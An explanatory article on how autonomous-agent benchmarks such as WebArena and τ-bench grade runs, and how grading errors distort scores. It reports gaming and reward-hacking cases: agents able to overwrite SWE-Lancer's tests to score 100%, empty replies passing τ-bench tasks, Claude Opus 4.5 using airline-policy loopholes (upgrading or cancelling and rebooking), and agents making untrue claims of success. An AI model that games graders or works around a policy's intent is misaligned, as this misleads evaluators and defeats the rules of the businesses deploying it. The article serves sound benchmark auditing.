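# How benchmarks for autonomous AI agents grade success: pass/fail checks, unit tests and scoring of the work produced

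## How an agent's run is turned into a score

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a booking system, over many steps to carry out an instruction. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks with a procedure for deciding whether an agent completed them. The score is usually a single number, the percentage of tasks that this procedure marks as passed. Many older benchmarks for language models used multiple-choice questions, which are marked by comparing the chosen letter with the correct one. An agent's work is harder to mark because the result may be an edited code repository or a changed database, and the benchmark's designers have to decide in advance which of the many possible results count as correct.

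### The parts of a run

A flight booking, the example that Zhu uses in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, shows the parts. The agent must book a ticket from San Francisco to Detroit for 22 August 2025 on a budget of $350. That instruction and the conditions for success make up the *task*. The *environment* is the world in which the agent acts, here a simulated airline with a database and some booking tools. A *run* is one attempt by the agent at the task, and the *trajectory* is the record of what the agent saw and did along the way. If the agent leaves behind something a person could use, such as a file, a code change or a report, that is the *artifact*. The *grader* is whatever turns the finished run into a score. (Terms vary. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, has "trial" for a run and "transcript" for a trajectory.)

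A benchmark task usually includes more than an instruction. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on jobs done through a command line, is typical. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists five components for each of its tasks: the instruction, a packaged computer system with the necessary software, a reference solution (one the benchmark's creators consider correct), test code that runs after the agent stops, and limits on processor, memory and time. The limits help determine whether a run passes. On the repaired version of the benchmark, more than half of the failed runs had run out of time, so a failure there often doesn't show whether the agent could have done the job with more time.

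### What the grader reads

A grader can read the agent's final answer, the final state of the environment, the artifact or the trajectory, and the choice can change the verdict. The final answer is the right thing to read for a task such as "find the cheapest fare", but it is weak evidence for a task that changes something. An agent may say it booked a flight, for example, but Anthropic's guide defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes an extreme case in MedAgentBench, a benchmark built around medical records. When an agent sends a request to change a record, the environment returns a success message, but no code makes the change. The maintainers chose and documented this simplification. The grader then scores the agent's message because there is no altered record to inspect.

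An agent can reach the correct final state by taking forbidden steps, so checking only that state can miss them. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of customer-service work in regulated industries, checks the outcome and the process separately. Seven models attempted 120 tasks each, for a total of 840 runs. Of the 582 runs that passed the outcome check, 466 (80%) failed the process check. Those 466 were 55% of all runs.

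The trajectory also contains evidence of how an agent reached a correct answer. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-examined 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They checked whether the benchmark's grader gave the same verdict again, whether the answer came from traceable work, whether the agent's closing claims were true, and whether the score stayed stable over five runs. Only 19 passes met all four conditions. The other 65 are not all false passes, because a task also falls short if its score is unstable or its grader cannot be re-run offline. The original score does not distinguish the 65 from the 19.

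### Scripts, tests, models and people

The simplest grader is a script that compares the result with a reference. Scripts cost little to run and usually return the same verdict every time, but they can match answers too strictly. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results, one grader penalised "96.12" because the reference value was "96.124991…". The score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on that benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after a researcher found this and other faults, though part of the increase came from a less restrictive harness, the software that connects the model to its tools.

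Scripts can also accept incorrect work. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines a data-processing task in Agents' Last Exam whose grader compares five aggregate counts but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to. A solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks.

Benchmarks usually grade code with unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and check that it behaves as expected. The best-known example is SWE-bench, which is built from real software bugs. Unit tests have an advantage over text comparison because two programs that look nothing alike can both pass, but the tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to test.

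When a script can't check the work, a benchmark can use a model judge, a language or vision model that reads the work and grades it, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria, which may carry different weights). A model judge can accept a paraphrase that a script would reject, but it can also be inconsistent. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, uses one model judge for all its tasks, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on 500 of them. They submitted identical input twice, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and the verdict changed on 72 tasks. On 47 tasks, the judge rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer.

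Developers calibrate the other kinds of grader against humans. Human graders are slow and expensive, and experts can disagree about what makes a good result on open-ended work such as a research report.

### From verdicts to a percentage

Most benchmarks behind headline scores use *binary success*, which scores a task 1 if all of it counts as done and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average of these ones and zeros. Other benchmarks give *partial credit*, a score between 0 and 1 for a task done in part.

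That average reflects variation both between runs of the same task and between tasks. An agent can behave differently each time it attempts a task, so each task has its own probability of success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) defines this probability for a given agent and grader. The true pass rate on a benchmark is the mean of these probabilities over its tasks. Suppose one agent has a 60% chance on every task, while another always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and never on the rest. Both average 60%, but the first would succeed three times in a row on only about 22% of tasks, while the second would still do so on 60%. Some benchmarks therefore report *pass^k*, the probability that all of *k* runs succeed, or the far more lenient *pass@k*, the probability that at least one does.

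### Task validity and outcome validity

A percentage like this is supposed to measure an ability, and the inference from score to ability can break in two places. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gave each its own condition:

- *Task validity*: an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability being tested.
- *Outcome validity*: a run gets a passing grade if and only if the agent did the task.

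KernelBench violates outcome validity. It asks for small programs that run on graphics processors and tests them on random inputs, but it varies only the inputs' values, not their shape or memory layout. Programs that would break under other conditions therefore pass, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstates correctness by 31 percentage points. They count SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, as a failure of task validity. Its test files were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password, using a test that always passes, and score 100% without completing any of the jobs.

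Zhu and colleagues built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from these two conditions and a third part on how benchmarks report their results. They collected 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers use or that had won academic awards, and assessed ten of them in depth. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. According to the item scores on the checklist's project page, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, five benchmarks fell short on both kinds of validity, and only Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, got full marks on both. A "flaw" here means at least one unmet item on the checklist, so the counts show how common problems are but give little indication of how much each one changes a score.

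Task validity and outcome validity are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that does nothing can pass some tasks. The paper's introduction presents this as a failure of task validity, but the project page gives τ-bench 100 out of 100 for task validity and deducts the points from outcome validity. The distinction makes little difference to someone reading the score, because in both cases an agent gets credit without having the ability being tested.

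### How grading errors add up

Outcome validity fails in two directions. A *false pass* is a run graded as successful although the agent did not properly do the task; a *false fail* is the reverse. The false-pass rate is the share of undone tasks that the grader passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of properly done tasks that it fails. The score then follows from simple bookkeeping:

**observed pass rate = true rate × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate**

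Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, state this for model judges, but nothing in the derivation depends on the grader being a model. Take an agent that truly does 60% of its tasks, and a grader with 10% false fails and 20% false passes. Over 100 runs:

| | Graded pass | Graded fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Task not done | 8 | 32 | 40 |
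| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The benchmark reports a score of 62%, two points above the true rate of 60%. But 8 of the 62 passes, about 13%, are wrong, and so are 6 of the 38 fails. These 14 errors barely change the score because they mostly cancel out. A plausible score is therefore poor evidence that the individual verdicts are sound, which matters a good deal to anyone who uses the passes one by one, for instance as training data or as examples of what an agent can do.

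How nearly the errors cancel also depends on the agent's true success rate. With these error rates, the score is correct when the true rate is two thirds, too high when it is lower and too low when it is higher. An agent that can't complete any tasks scores 20%, and one that completes them all scores 90%. This narrower range also shrinks the differences between agents, so a true gap of 20 points appears as 14.

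Anyone who knows the two error rates can recover the true 60% from the measured 62% by calculating (62% − 20%) ÷ (100% − 10% − 20%). Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it is a standard way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prefer to have people grade a small sample and subtract the judge's average error, and they prove that this gives tighter estimates in large samples. Lee and colleagues reply that such alternatives can become biased when the human-graded sample differs from the runs under test.

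Either way, someone has to check verdicts by hand, and published audits seldom give the rates that the formula needs. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 failed runs from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the grader had rejected good work, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. These are shares of the fails, which differ from the false-fail rate. In the table above, a false-fail rate of 10% makes 16% of the fails wrong. The sample also contained no passes, so it can't be used to estimate false passes. Zhang and colleagues tested graders on solutions whose correctness they already knew. In 27 of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, the grader accepted a wrong solution or rejected a right one. Across the six benchmarks they audited, leniency was the more common fault. This is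 not an error rate over runs either, because a flaw in a grader affects a score only if an agent submits work that triggers it.

A deeper problem is that a judge's error rates may change from one agent to the next. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared model judges' verdicts with test results for 35 coding agents and found that the judges accepted failed code more often when it came from more capable agents. In the worked example, a new version of the agent with the same true success rate of 60% but a false-pass rate of 30% would score 66%, four points higher than the old version despite being no better. In Li's data, using the judge's error rates on the old version to correct the new version's score raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5.

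Errors of this size affect more than leaderboard rankings, because developers use the scores to decide what is safe to release. In its audit *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI writes that such results inform its deployment and safety decisions, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark it had recommended, were broken. Some had tests that rejected working code, and others had tests that let incomplete fixes through.

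## How WebArena checks answers, addresses and page contents

WebArena wrongly passes some attempts and wrongly fails others, because it combines several simple graders that fail in different ways. It has 812 tasks on copies of several kinds of website: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum modelled on Reddit, a GitLab site for software projects, and a map. Testers host the copies themselves, so the contents don't change as they would on the live web, and the testers can reset them after a run that alters something. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *WebArena* (2023), many other benchmarks compared an agent's actions with a recorded list of correct actions. That comparison fails an agent that reaches the right result by another route, so WebArena checks the result instead.

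### The five checks

| Check | Example task | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Name the customer with the most cancellations | The answer is identical to "Samantha Jones" |
| Required substring | Find the name and email address of the customer with a given phone number | The answer contains "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
| Model-judged match | Compare the walking and driving times between two places | GPT-4 judges the answer equivalent to "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min" |
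| Web address | Open the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to me | The browser ends at the address of that filtered list |
| Page contents | Post a question asking whether I need a car in NYC | The newest post is in the "nyc" forum and contains "a car in NYC" |

Exact match, required substring and the model judge all grade the agent's final answer. Zhou and colleagues used exact match for answers with a standard form, substrings for lists and key facts, and the judge for answers that people could phrase in many ways. The address check suits tasks that ask the agent to open a page. For tasks that change something on a site, a short program fetches the relevant content and checks it for required words. Depending on the site, the content comes from a database query, the site's programming interface or one element of the page.

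In the forum task, the agent opens the forum, writes a post and submits it. After the agent stops, the grader uses the last state of the run to find the address of the newest post, opens that page and reads the post's text with a line of JavaScript. It then checks that the address contains "/f/nyc", which places the post in the New York forum, and that the text contains "a car in NYC". If both conditions hold, the run scores 1, regardless of how the agent found the forum. An agent that posts the right question in the wrong forum scores 0, and so does one that writes "New York" instead of "NYC".

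Some tasks are impossible by design. The shop's website gives no contact number, for example, so the correct response to a request for one is "N/A". Zhou and colleagues included these tasks to test whether an agent reports that it can't find something or makes up an answer.

### How each check goes wrong

Exact match is too strict when a correct answer is worded differently. If the expected answer is "Samantha Jones", it rejects "The customer is Samantha Jones". Dong and colleagues found an overly strict text check in a task about the top ten posts in a forum on books. The agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but WebArena failed it.

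Substring checks have the opposite weakness, because they ignore everything in the answer except the required text. An agent asked for one customer's details could pass by returning every name and email address in the shop. It could also pass by writing that the customer is *not* Sean Miller, since the answer would still contain the required name. Zhu and colleagues list both problems among WebArena's unmet checklist items.

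The model judge should handle both cases, since it grades the answer's meaning. Its prompt instructs it to help a teacher grade a student's answer against a reference and includes a warning that the wording may differ. The judge outputs "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect", and only "correct" earns a point. Zhu and colleagues describe an error on a task that asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes. The agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which adds up to 53 minutes, but the judge accepted the answer.

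Zhu and colleagues write in their findings that WebArena never validated its judge, although they give it credit for doing so in their item scores. Zhou and colleagues did test the judge. They checked 40 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 39. They also generated 1,800 test cases with dates and durations in different formats, and GPT-4 got all of them right. But these cases tested whether two expressions meant the same thing, with wrong answers drawn at random. Seeing that "2:58" means "2h58min" is easier than noticing that two numbers in a sentence don't add up to a third. The test suited most of the judge's work, since 49 of the 82 examples that needed the judge had a date or duration as the answer, but it gave little evidence of how well the judge handles answers that call for arithmetic.

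The judge also accepts an empty reply as equivalent to "N/A", so an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstates performance by 1.4% to 5.2% because of padded answers, empty answers and unreliable judging. The impossible tasks can reward giving up too early even when the grader works as intended. When Zhou and colleagues told a GPT-4 agent to stop if a task seemed impossible, it passed 78% of the impossible tasks, compared with 44% without that instruction. But it also gave up on 55% of the feasible tasks and scored 11.7% overall instead of 14.4%.

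An address check can give credit for an unfinished task. An agent asked to report a figure might open the right page but never give the figure. The original WebArena could pass such a run because it checked only whether the agent had reached the page, according to the documentation for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, a repaired version of the benchmark.

The programs that read page contents have a different weakness, since they check only what their designers programmed them to fetch. In the forum example, an agent could post the question, delete somebody else's post and still pass. Catching this would require comparing the rest of the site before and after the run.

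All five checks also depend on a correct reference solution. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a task to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The reference answer is that this can't be done, because the shop can't sort by rating and has too many products in the category. One agent bought a product with a 100% rating, which seems a reasonable reading of the request, and was marked as failing. Drawing on earlier reviews, Miyai and colleagues estimate that about 20% of WebArena tasks have ambiguous instructions or annotation errors.

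The human score on WebArena, 78%, is weak support for that figure because it is a poor estimate of how many tasks are possible. The score comes from five computer science students, who attempted one task from each of 170 templates. Zhou and colleagues attributed half of the students' failures to misread requests, such as giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time, and to incomplete answers and unfinished actions. In the other half, the students strayed further from the task. These were mostly ordinary human mistakes, but *WebATLAS* (2025), a paper on a web agent, cites the score as evidence that many of the tasks cannot be performed.

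Some developers have replaced WebArena's graders because of their faults. Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025), in *Surfer 2*, report that the French company H's agent scored 69.6%. They kept the checks on addresses and page contents, but had five GPT-4.1 judges vote on the agent's answers. They put the error rate of model-based grading at 5–10%. Two published WebArena scores may therefore come from different graders, and a gap of a few points between them could be due to the grading alone.

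### Re-examining 150 failed runs

In their audit, which found 15.3% of fail verdicts to be wrong, Dong and colleagues compare WebArena with four benchmarks that use other graders. VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images, and checks visual evidence as well as the answers, addresses and pages that WebArena checks. WorkArena sets office tasks in ServiceNow, a commercial system for managing business processes, and checks the fields of records the agent should have created or changed. AssistantBench contains questions about the open web and compares the agent's answers with reference answers. OSWorld tests desktop work by checking the final state of a virtual computer.

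Dong and colleagues drew the runs at random from public records, spreading them across agents and applications. They took 60 from three OSWorld agents and 98 from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs that experts had labelled. They set eight aside to calibrate their labelling guide. The original graders had marked all of the remaining 150 as failures.

Two models from different developers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently labelled every run. Each used the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots to label the run a genuine failure, a false fail, a broken task or unclear. For genuine failures, they also recorded what had gone wrong. Their labels differed on the verdict or the kind of failure in 74 runs. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 runs and another 30 on which the models had agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. Where the two human groups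 agreed, their label was final, and a majority vote decided the rest. The remaining 46 labels come from the two models alone.

| Benchmark | Failed runs checked | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Genuine failures | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 47 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 13.0% |
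| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 23 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 16 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 122 | 15.3% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same share of wrong verdicts, but for unrelated reasons. All five wrong verdicts on WebArena came from text matching that rejected acceptable answers, which a better grader could fix. On AssistantBench, the live web caused the problem. One agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo, switched to Google and ran into a CAPTCHA. No grader can fix that, because the agent never had a fair chance to do the task. WorkArena had no detected errors, probably because a field in a business record leaves less room for different wording than an answer in prose.

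These differences between benchmarks are tentative. The audit's 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is 10.4% to 22.0%. The same method gives about 10% to 42% for WebArena (5 in 23) and 0% to 14% for WorkArena (0 in 24).

The labels are also uncertain. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, one model labeled 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, while one human group labeled 20.2% as wrong. The human groups agreed with each other on 86% of these runs, a figure that is low partly because the set included every run on which the models disagreed. Without screenshots, the number of false fails that GPT-5.5 detected fell from 14 to 8, and Claude's fell from 10 to 6, so an audit that relies on text logs could miss many of them.

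The sample contained only failures, so a grader that accepted almost anything would look excellent in the table, because it would rarely reject good work. WorkArena's result therefore doesn't show that its passes are correct.

The original AgentRewardBench study compared expert labels with the benchmarks' own grades and found that rule-based graders tend to under-report success on web tasks. This supports the audit's findings, but the evidence is only partly independent because 93 of the 150 audited runs came from the same collection. Although the two studies labelled those runs separately, anything unusual about the choice of agents or tasks would affect both.

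### Raw and corrected scores on WebArena-Lite

Reviewing every failed run on a benchmark shows more directly how false fails affect its score. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) did this for a subset of 165 WebArena tasks that researchers often use because it is cheaper to run and supposedly of higher quality. They ran GPT-5.5 in four set-ups, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions. The agent always kept a structured memory of what its actions had achieved, and in two set-ups it also received a written guide to the steps that similar tasks require.

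| Set-up | Action limit | Original score | Score after review | Successes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 |
| Memory and guide | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 |
| Memory | 25 | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 |
| Memory and guide | 25 | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 |

Reviewers changed a fail to a pass only if the website's state or the final answer showed that the agent had met the request. They accepted equivalent formats, harmless extra text, and lists in any order unless the task specified one. They rejected half-completed forms and answers that the page didn't support, and they disregarded the agent's claims of success when these conflicted with the evidence. In one run, they kept the fail because the agent had entered the right dates for a sales report but never ran it, even though its memory recorded substantial progress.

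Across the four set-ups, the reviewers found 47 successes among 468 failed runs, so about 10% of the fail verdicts were wrong. Dong and colleagues found a higher rate, 21.7%, in their WebArena sample, but that sample had only 23 runs, and 10% is just inside its wide margin of error. The recovered runs made up between 15.5% and 24.6% of all successes after review, depending on the set-up. If every original pass was correct, these percentages are the false-fail rates needed to correct a benchmark score. But Gan and colleagues re-checked only failures, so any false passes still count as successes in the scores both before and after review. The scores after review are better estimates of the agent's success rate only if false passes are rare.

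Grading errors affected the comparisons between set-ups as well as the level of the scores. With a limit of 15 actions, the original grader credited the agent with 49 tasks both with and without the guide, while the reviewers found a difference of three. Without the guide, raising the limit to 25 actions lowered the original score by six tasks but the reviewed score by only one. Gan and colleagues warn against comparing the two limits directly, each set-up had only one run per task, and the effects of the guide were not statistically significant. Still, a developer who saw only the original scores could easily have concluded that extra actions made the agent without the guide worse, when most of the drop came from grading errors.

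The reviewers could also have made mistakes. They knew that the grader had failed each run, and only ambiguous cases went to a second reviewer. Reporting the original score next to the corrected one, with the reason for each change, at least lets others dispute individual decisions.

### Repairing the graders

A simple fix is to tell agents exactly how to answer. Miyai and colleagues did this in WebChoreArena, a set of 532 harder tasks on WebArena's websites. They kept the original kinds of check but added instructions such as "Provide only the answer without any additional words". They needed a model judge for only 24 tasks. They reviewed its 72 verdicts on three models' answers and agreed with 70. Both disagreements were over an abbreviated product name.

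ServiceNow's WebArena Verified goes further and changes the tasks, answers and graders, but keeps the same websites. Its paper, *WebArena Verified*, describes how the team audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected checks that didn't fit their tasks. The new version reduced false fails by about 11% for the one agent on which the team measured the effect.

Agents now have to answer in a structured record with separate fields for the type of task (retrieving information, changing something or navigating to a page), the outcome and any retrieved data. In one task, the agent must report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. Its answer can mix "Jan", "Feb" and "March", because the grader converts the months to a common form before comparing them with the reference. The grader also compares each month's count, so neither a list of every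 number on the page nor a plausible sentence with the wrong total would pass. It uses fixed rules to convert dates, currencies, addresses and other common types of data, and it doesn't use a model judge.

The outcome field replaces the single "N/A" for impossible tasks. An agent must now state what kind of obstacle it met, such as missing information or a lack of permission, and an empty reply is no longer valid. The task type deals with agents that open the right page but never report what they found, because a run labelled as navigation fails a retrieval task.

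The new grader checks what the agent did on the site by reading a log of the requests that the browser sent to the server. Each entry gives the address, the kind of request and the server's response. For the task "Open my todos page", for example, the grader looks for a visit to "/dashboard/todos" and for an answer that reports a successful navigation. The grader no longer depends on page layout, which can change when someone updates the site. Anyone with the log can also grade the run again without setting up the websites.

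The drawback is that a request shows how the agent worked and is only indirect evidence of what it achieved. Suppose a task is to change a product's price, and the expected request comes from the form for editing a single product. An agent that uses a bulk-editing page or the shop's programming interface could leave the same price in the database but send a different request. Unless the grader lists that request as an alternative, it will fail a run that WebArena's original approach, reading the resulting page, could pass. For such tasks, the repair brings back some of the dependence on a particular route that WebArena was designed to remove. A successful response from the server is also weaker evidence than the changed record itself.

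The task-type field can cause a similar problem. WebArena classes "Show me the ergonomic chair with the best rating" as navigation, but an agent could reasonably take it as a question and reply with the chair's name. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how clear it is from the revised instruction that the agent should open a page. Stored logs make such mistakes easier to correct, since the maintainers can add an alternative they missed and regrade the old runs.

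## How τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one

τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that the company Sierra released in 2024, compares the whole final database with the expected one, whereas WebArena's page checks read only part of a site. An agent that makes the right change but also a wrong one therefore fails. The drawback is that the grader accepts only one final state per task, so the task writers have to design tasks with a single right answer and record that answer correctly.

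### The conversation and its grade

In τ-bench, the agent works for a simulated shop or airline. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. The agent has tools for reading and changing the database, and it must follow a written policy on matters such as refunds and exchanges. The benchmark has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, and the airline's database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

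Grading takes four steps:

1. The conversation ends, either because the simulated customer sends a stop signal or because the agent calls a tool that closes the case, such as a transfer to a human colleague.
2. The grader resets the database and carries out the reference solution, a list of tool calls that the benchmark's authors wrote. If the result is identical to the database that the agent left behind, this check scores 1, and otherwise 0.
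3. If the agent had to tell the customer something, the grader searches its messages for the required text and again scores 1 or 0.
4. The grader multiplies the two scores.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel an order and know the refund amount. An agent that cancels the order but tells the customer the wrong amount scores 1 for the database and 0 for its reply, so its final score is 1 × 0 = 0.

The agent can look up any number of records without affecting the comparison, since only changes to the database count. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared runs with the reference solution. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each surplus or missing action that changes the database cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for actions that only read it. The grading rule probably accounts for part of this difference, because lookups don't change the database.

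Like other checks of the final state, the comparison misses skipped steps. Zhang and colleagues point out that in a refund task, the company's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before issuing the refund, but an agent that doesn't ask can still produce the expected database.

An exact comparison is fair only if the customer's instruction leads to only one final state. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones lacked necessary detail. In one case, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one.

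### Passing every time

τ-bench introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* runs of the same task, because an airline needs an agent that applies its rules to every customer. If each run independently has a 90% chance of success, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

In practice, testers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

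**pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)**

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, for example, the task's estimated pass^2 is 15 ÷ 28, or 54%.

GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If its chance of passing had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so its successes were concentrated in tasks it could do fairly reliably.

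The simulated customer's mistakes also count against the agent. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark's successor, reports a 40% error rate for the simulated customer in the original retail tasks, with 12% critical errors. If critical errors spoiled a random 12% of runs, a flawless agent would have a pass^8 of only 36%.

### An agent that does nothing

Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the reference solution leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses also leaves it unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for a GPT-4o agent. An agent that spammed its replies with text scored 40% on the airline tasks.

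Subtracting 38 points from every airline score wouldn't correct for this, because a working agent can give in to the customer and fail tasks that the silent agent passes. The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of them, or it would have scored at least 38%. Holding to a rule when a customer pushes back is a skill, but the grader can't distinguish it from silence. Repeated runs don't help either, because the silent agent passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^8 is also 38%.

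### The loophole in the airline policy

An exact comparison can also fail an agent for a solution that the task's designers didn't foresee. In one airline task, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later. The policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, so the expected response is a refusal. However, according to the model's reasoning quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the policy lets all passengers change cabin, including those in basic economy, and lets passengers in higher cabins change their flights. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore upgraded the ticket first and then moved the flights, but the grader failed the run.

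In the system card for Opus 4.5, a report on the model's tests before release, Anthropic describes a second loophole. The model sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one with the desired dates, reasoning that this wasn't a "modification".

The upgrade was arguably a success, because the agent's written policy permitted each step and the customer got the new dates by paying for a better ticket. Anthropic's announcement describes the solution as legitimate, and its guide for engineers calls it better for the user.

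The argument against this solution is that it defeats the purpose of the rule. The agent works for the airline as well as the customer, and the airline doesn't want people to change these tickets. According to the system card, the agent could also downgrade the ticket again afterwards, leaving the customer with the kind of changed booking the rule was meant to prevent. Anthropic calls this a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. It also acknowledges that in other contexts such behaviour could count as reward hacking, which means exploiting the wording of a rule or objective against its purpose.

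The upgrade looks more like a false fail than a real one, because the policy gave the agent no reason to think that the airline wanted to block every way of getting a new flight. When Anthropic added that explanation, Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes, so the original failures are poor evidence that the model ignores restrictions it has been told about. Cancelling and rebooking is harder to count as a success, because it amounts to modifying the booking.

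Following a policy as written and inferring an employer's wishes from an incomplete policy are different abilities. Someone might want to test the second, but a failed database comparison doesn't show which one the agent lacks. Anthropic advises against using τ²-bench's airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies.

### Conversations that never reached the grader

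τ-bench grades a run only after the conversation formally ends, and some agents stop without ending it. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found this problem in the results of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that tests many agents with shared software. HAL had run nine models in two harnesses: Tool-Calling, written for τ-bench, and Generalist, a general-purpose one. Liu examined the 41 airline tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. Generalist trailed by 13 points on these, which looked like the price of a general-purpose design.

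The gap came from how Generalist ended its conversations. It sent the customer one closing message and quit. The simulated customer usually didn't reply with the stop signal, and without that signal the grader didn't start and the leaderboard recorded a score of zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's.

Liu replayed the recorded actions from the ungraded runs and graded them by τ-bench's own rule. Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, matching Tool-Calling. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, it rose from 18% to 38%, compared with 41% for Tool-Calling. Generalist still trailed Tool-Calling with seven of the nine models, down from eight, but most gaps were now only a few points.

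Most of the recovered passes came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. An agent can pass these by changing nothing, as the silent agent did. Tool-Calling benefits from the same rule, so the comparison is fair, but 43% may overstate what either agent can do. The tasks that require a change give firmer evidence. Generalist's accuracy on them rose from 28% to 33%, and the agent had made the required change in all 23 recovered runs.

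The grader also contaminated the trajectories. It runs the reference solution in the same environment the agent used, and the environment adds those steps to the list of the agent's actions. Liu found such steps in 68% of HAL's 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the list showed the complete reference solution. Anyone who trains a model on these records, or counts the actions in them, is partly using the grader's steps.

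HAL's maintainers reproduced the findings within five weeks of Liu's report in September 2026. They added a notice that Generalist's scores are a lower bound, but left the scores unchanged.

### Corrections to the tasks and graders

Some reference solutions broke the policy that the agent had to follow. In one airline task, the reference solution issues a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. This customer wants to do neither, so the agent should not issue one. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that faults in the data capped scores at about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They reviewed every task, corrected the solutions, added detail to vague instructions and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. The correction to the certificate task is right, but under the original grading rule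 it creates another task that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

τ²-bench inherited the faulty airline tasks. Anthropic made its own corrections to them, including changes to deal with the loopholes, and sent these to the benchmark's authors. Both sets of corrections raised scores considerably:

| Model | Original airline score | Corrected score | Source of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | Cuadron and colleagues |
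| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | Cuadron and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | Cuadron and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | Anthropic |
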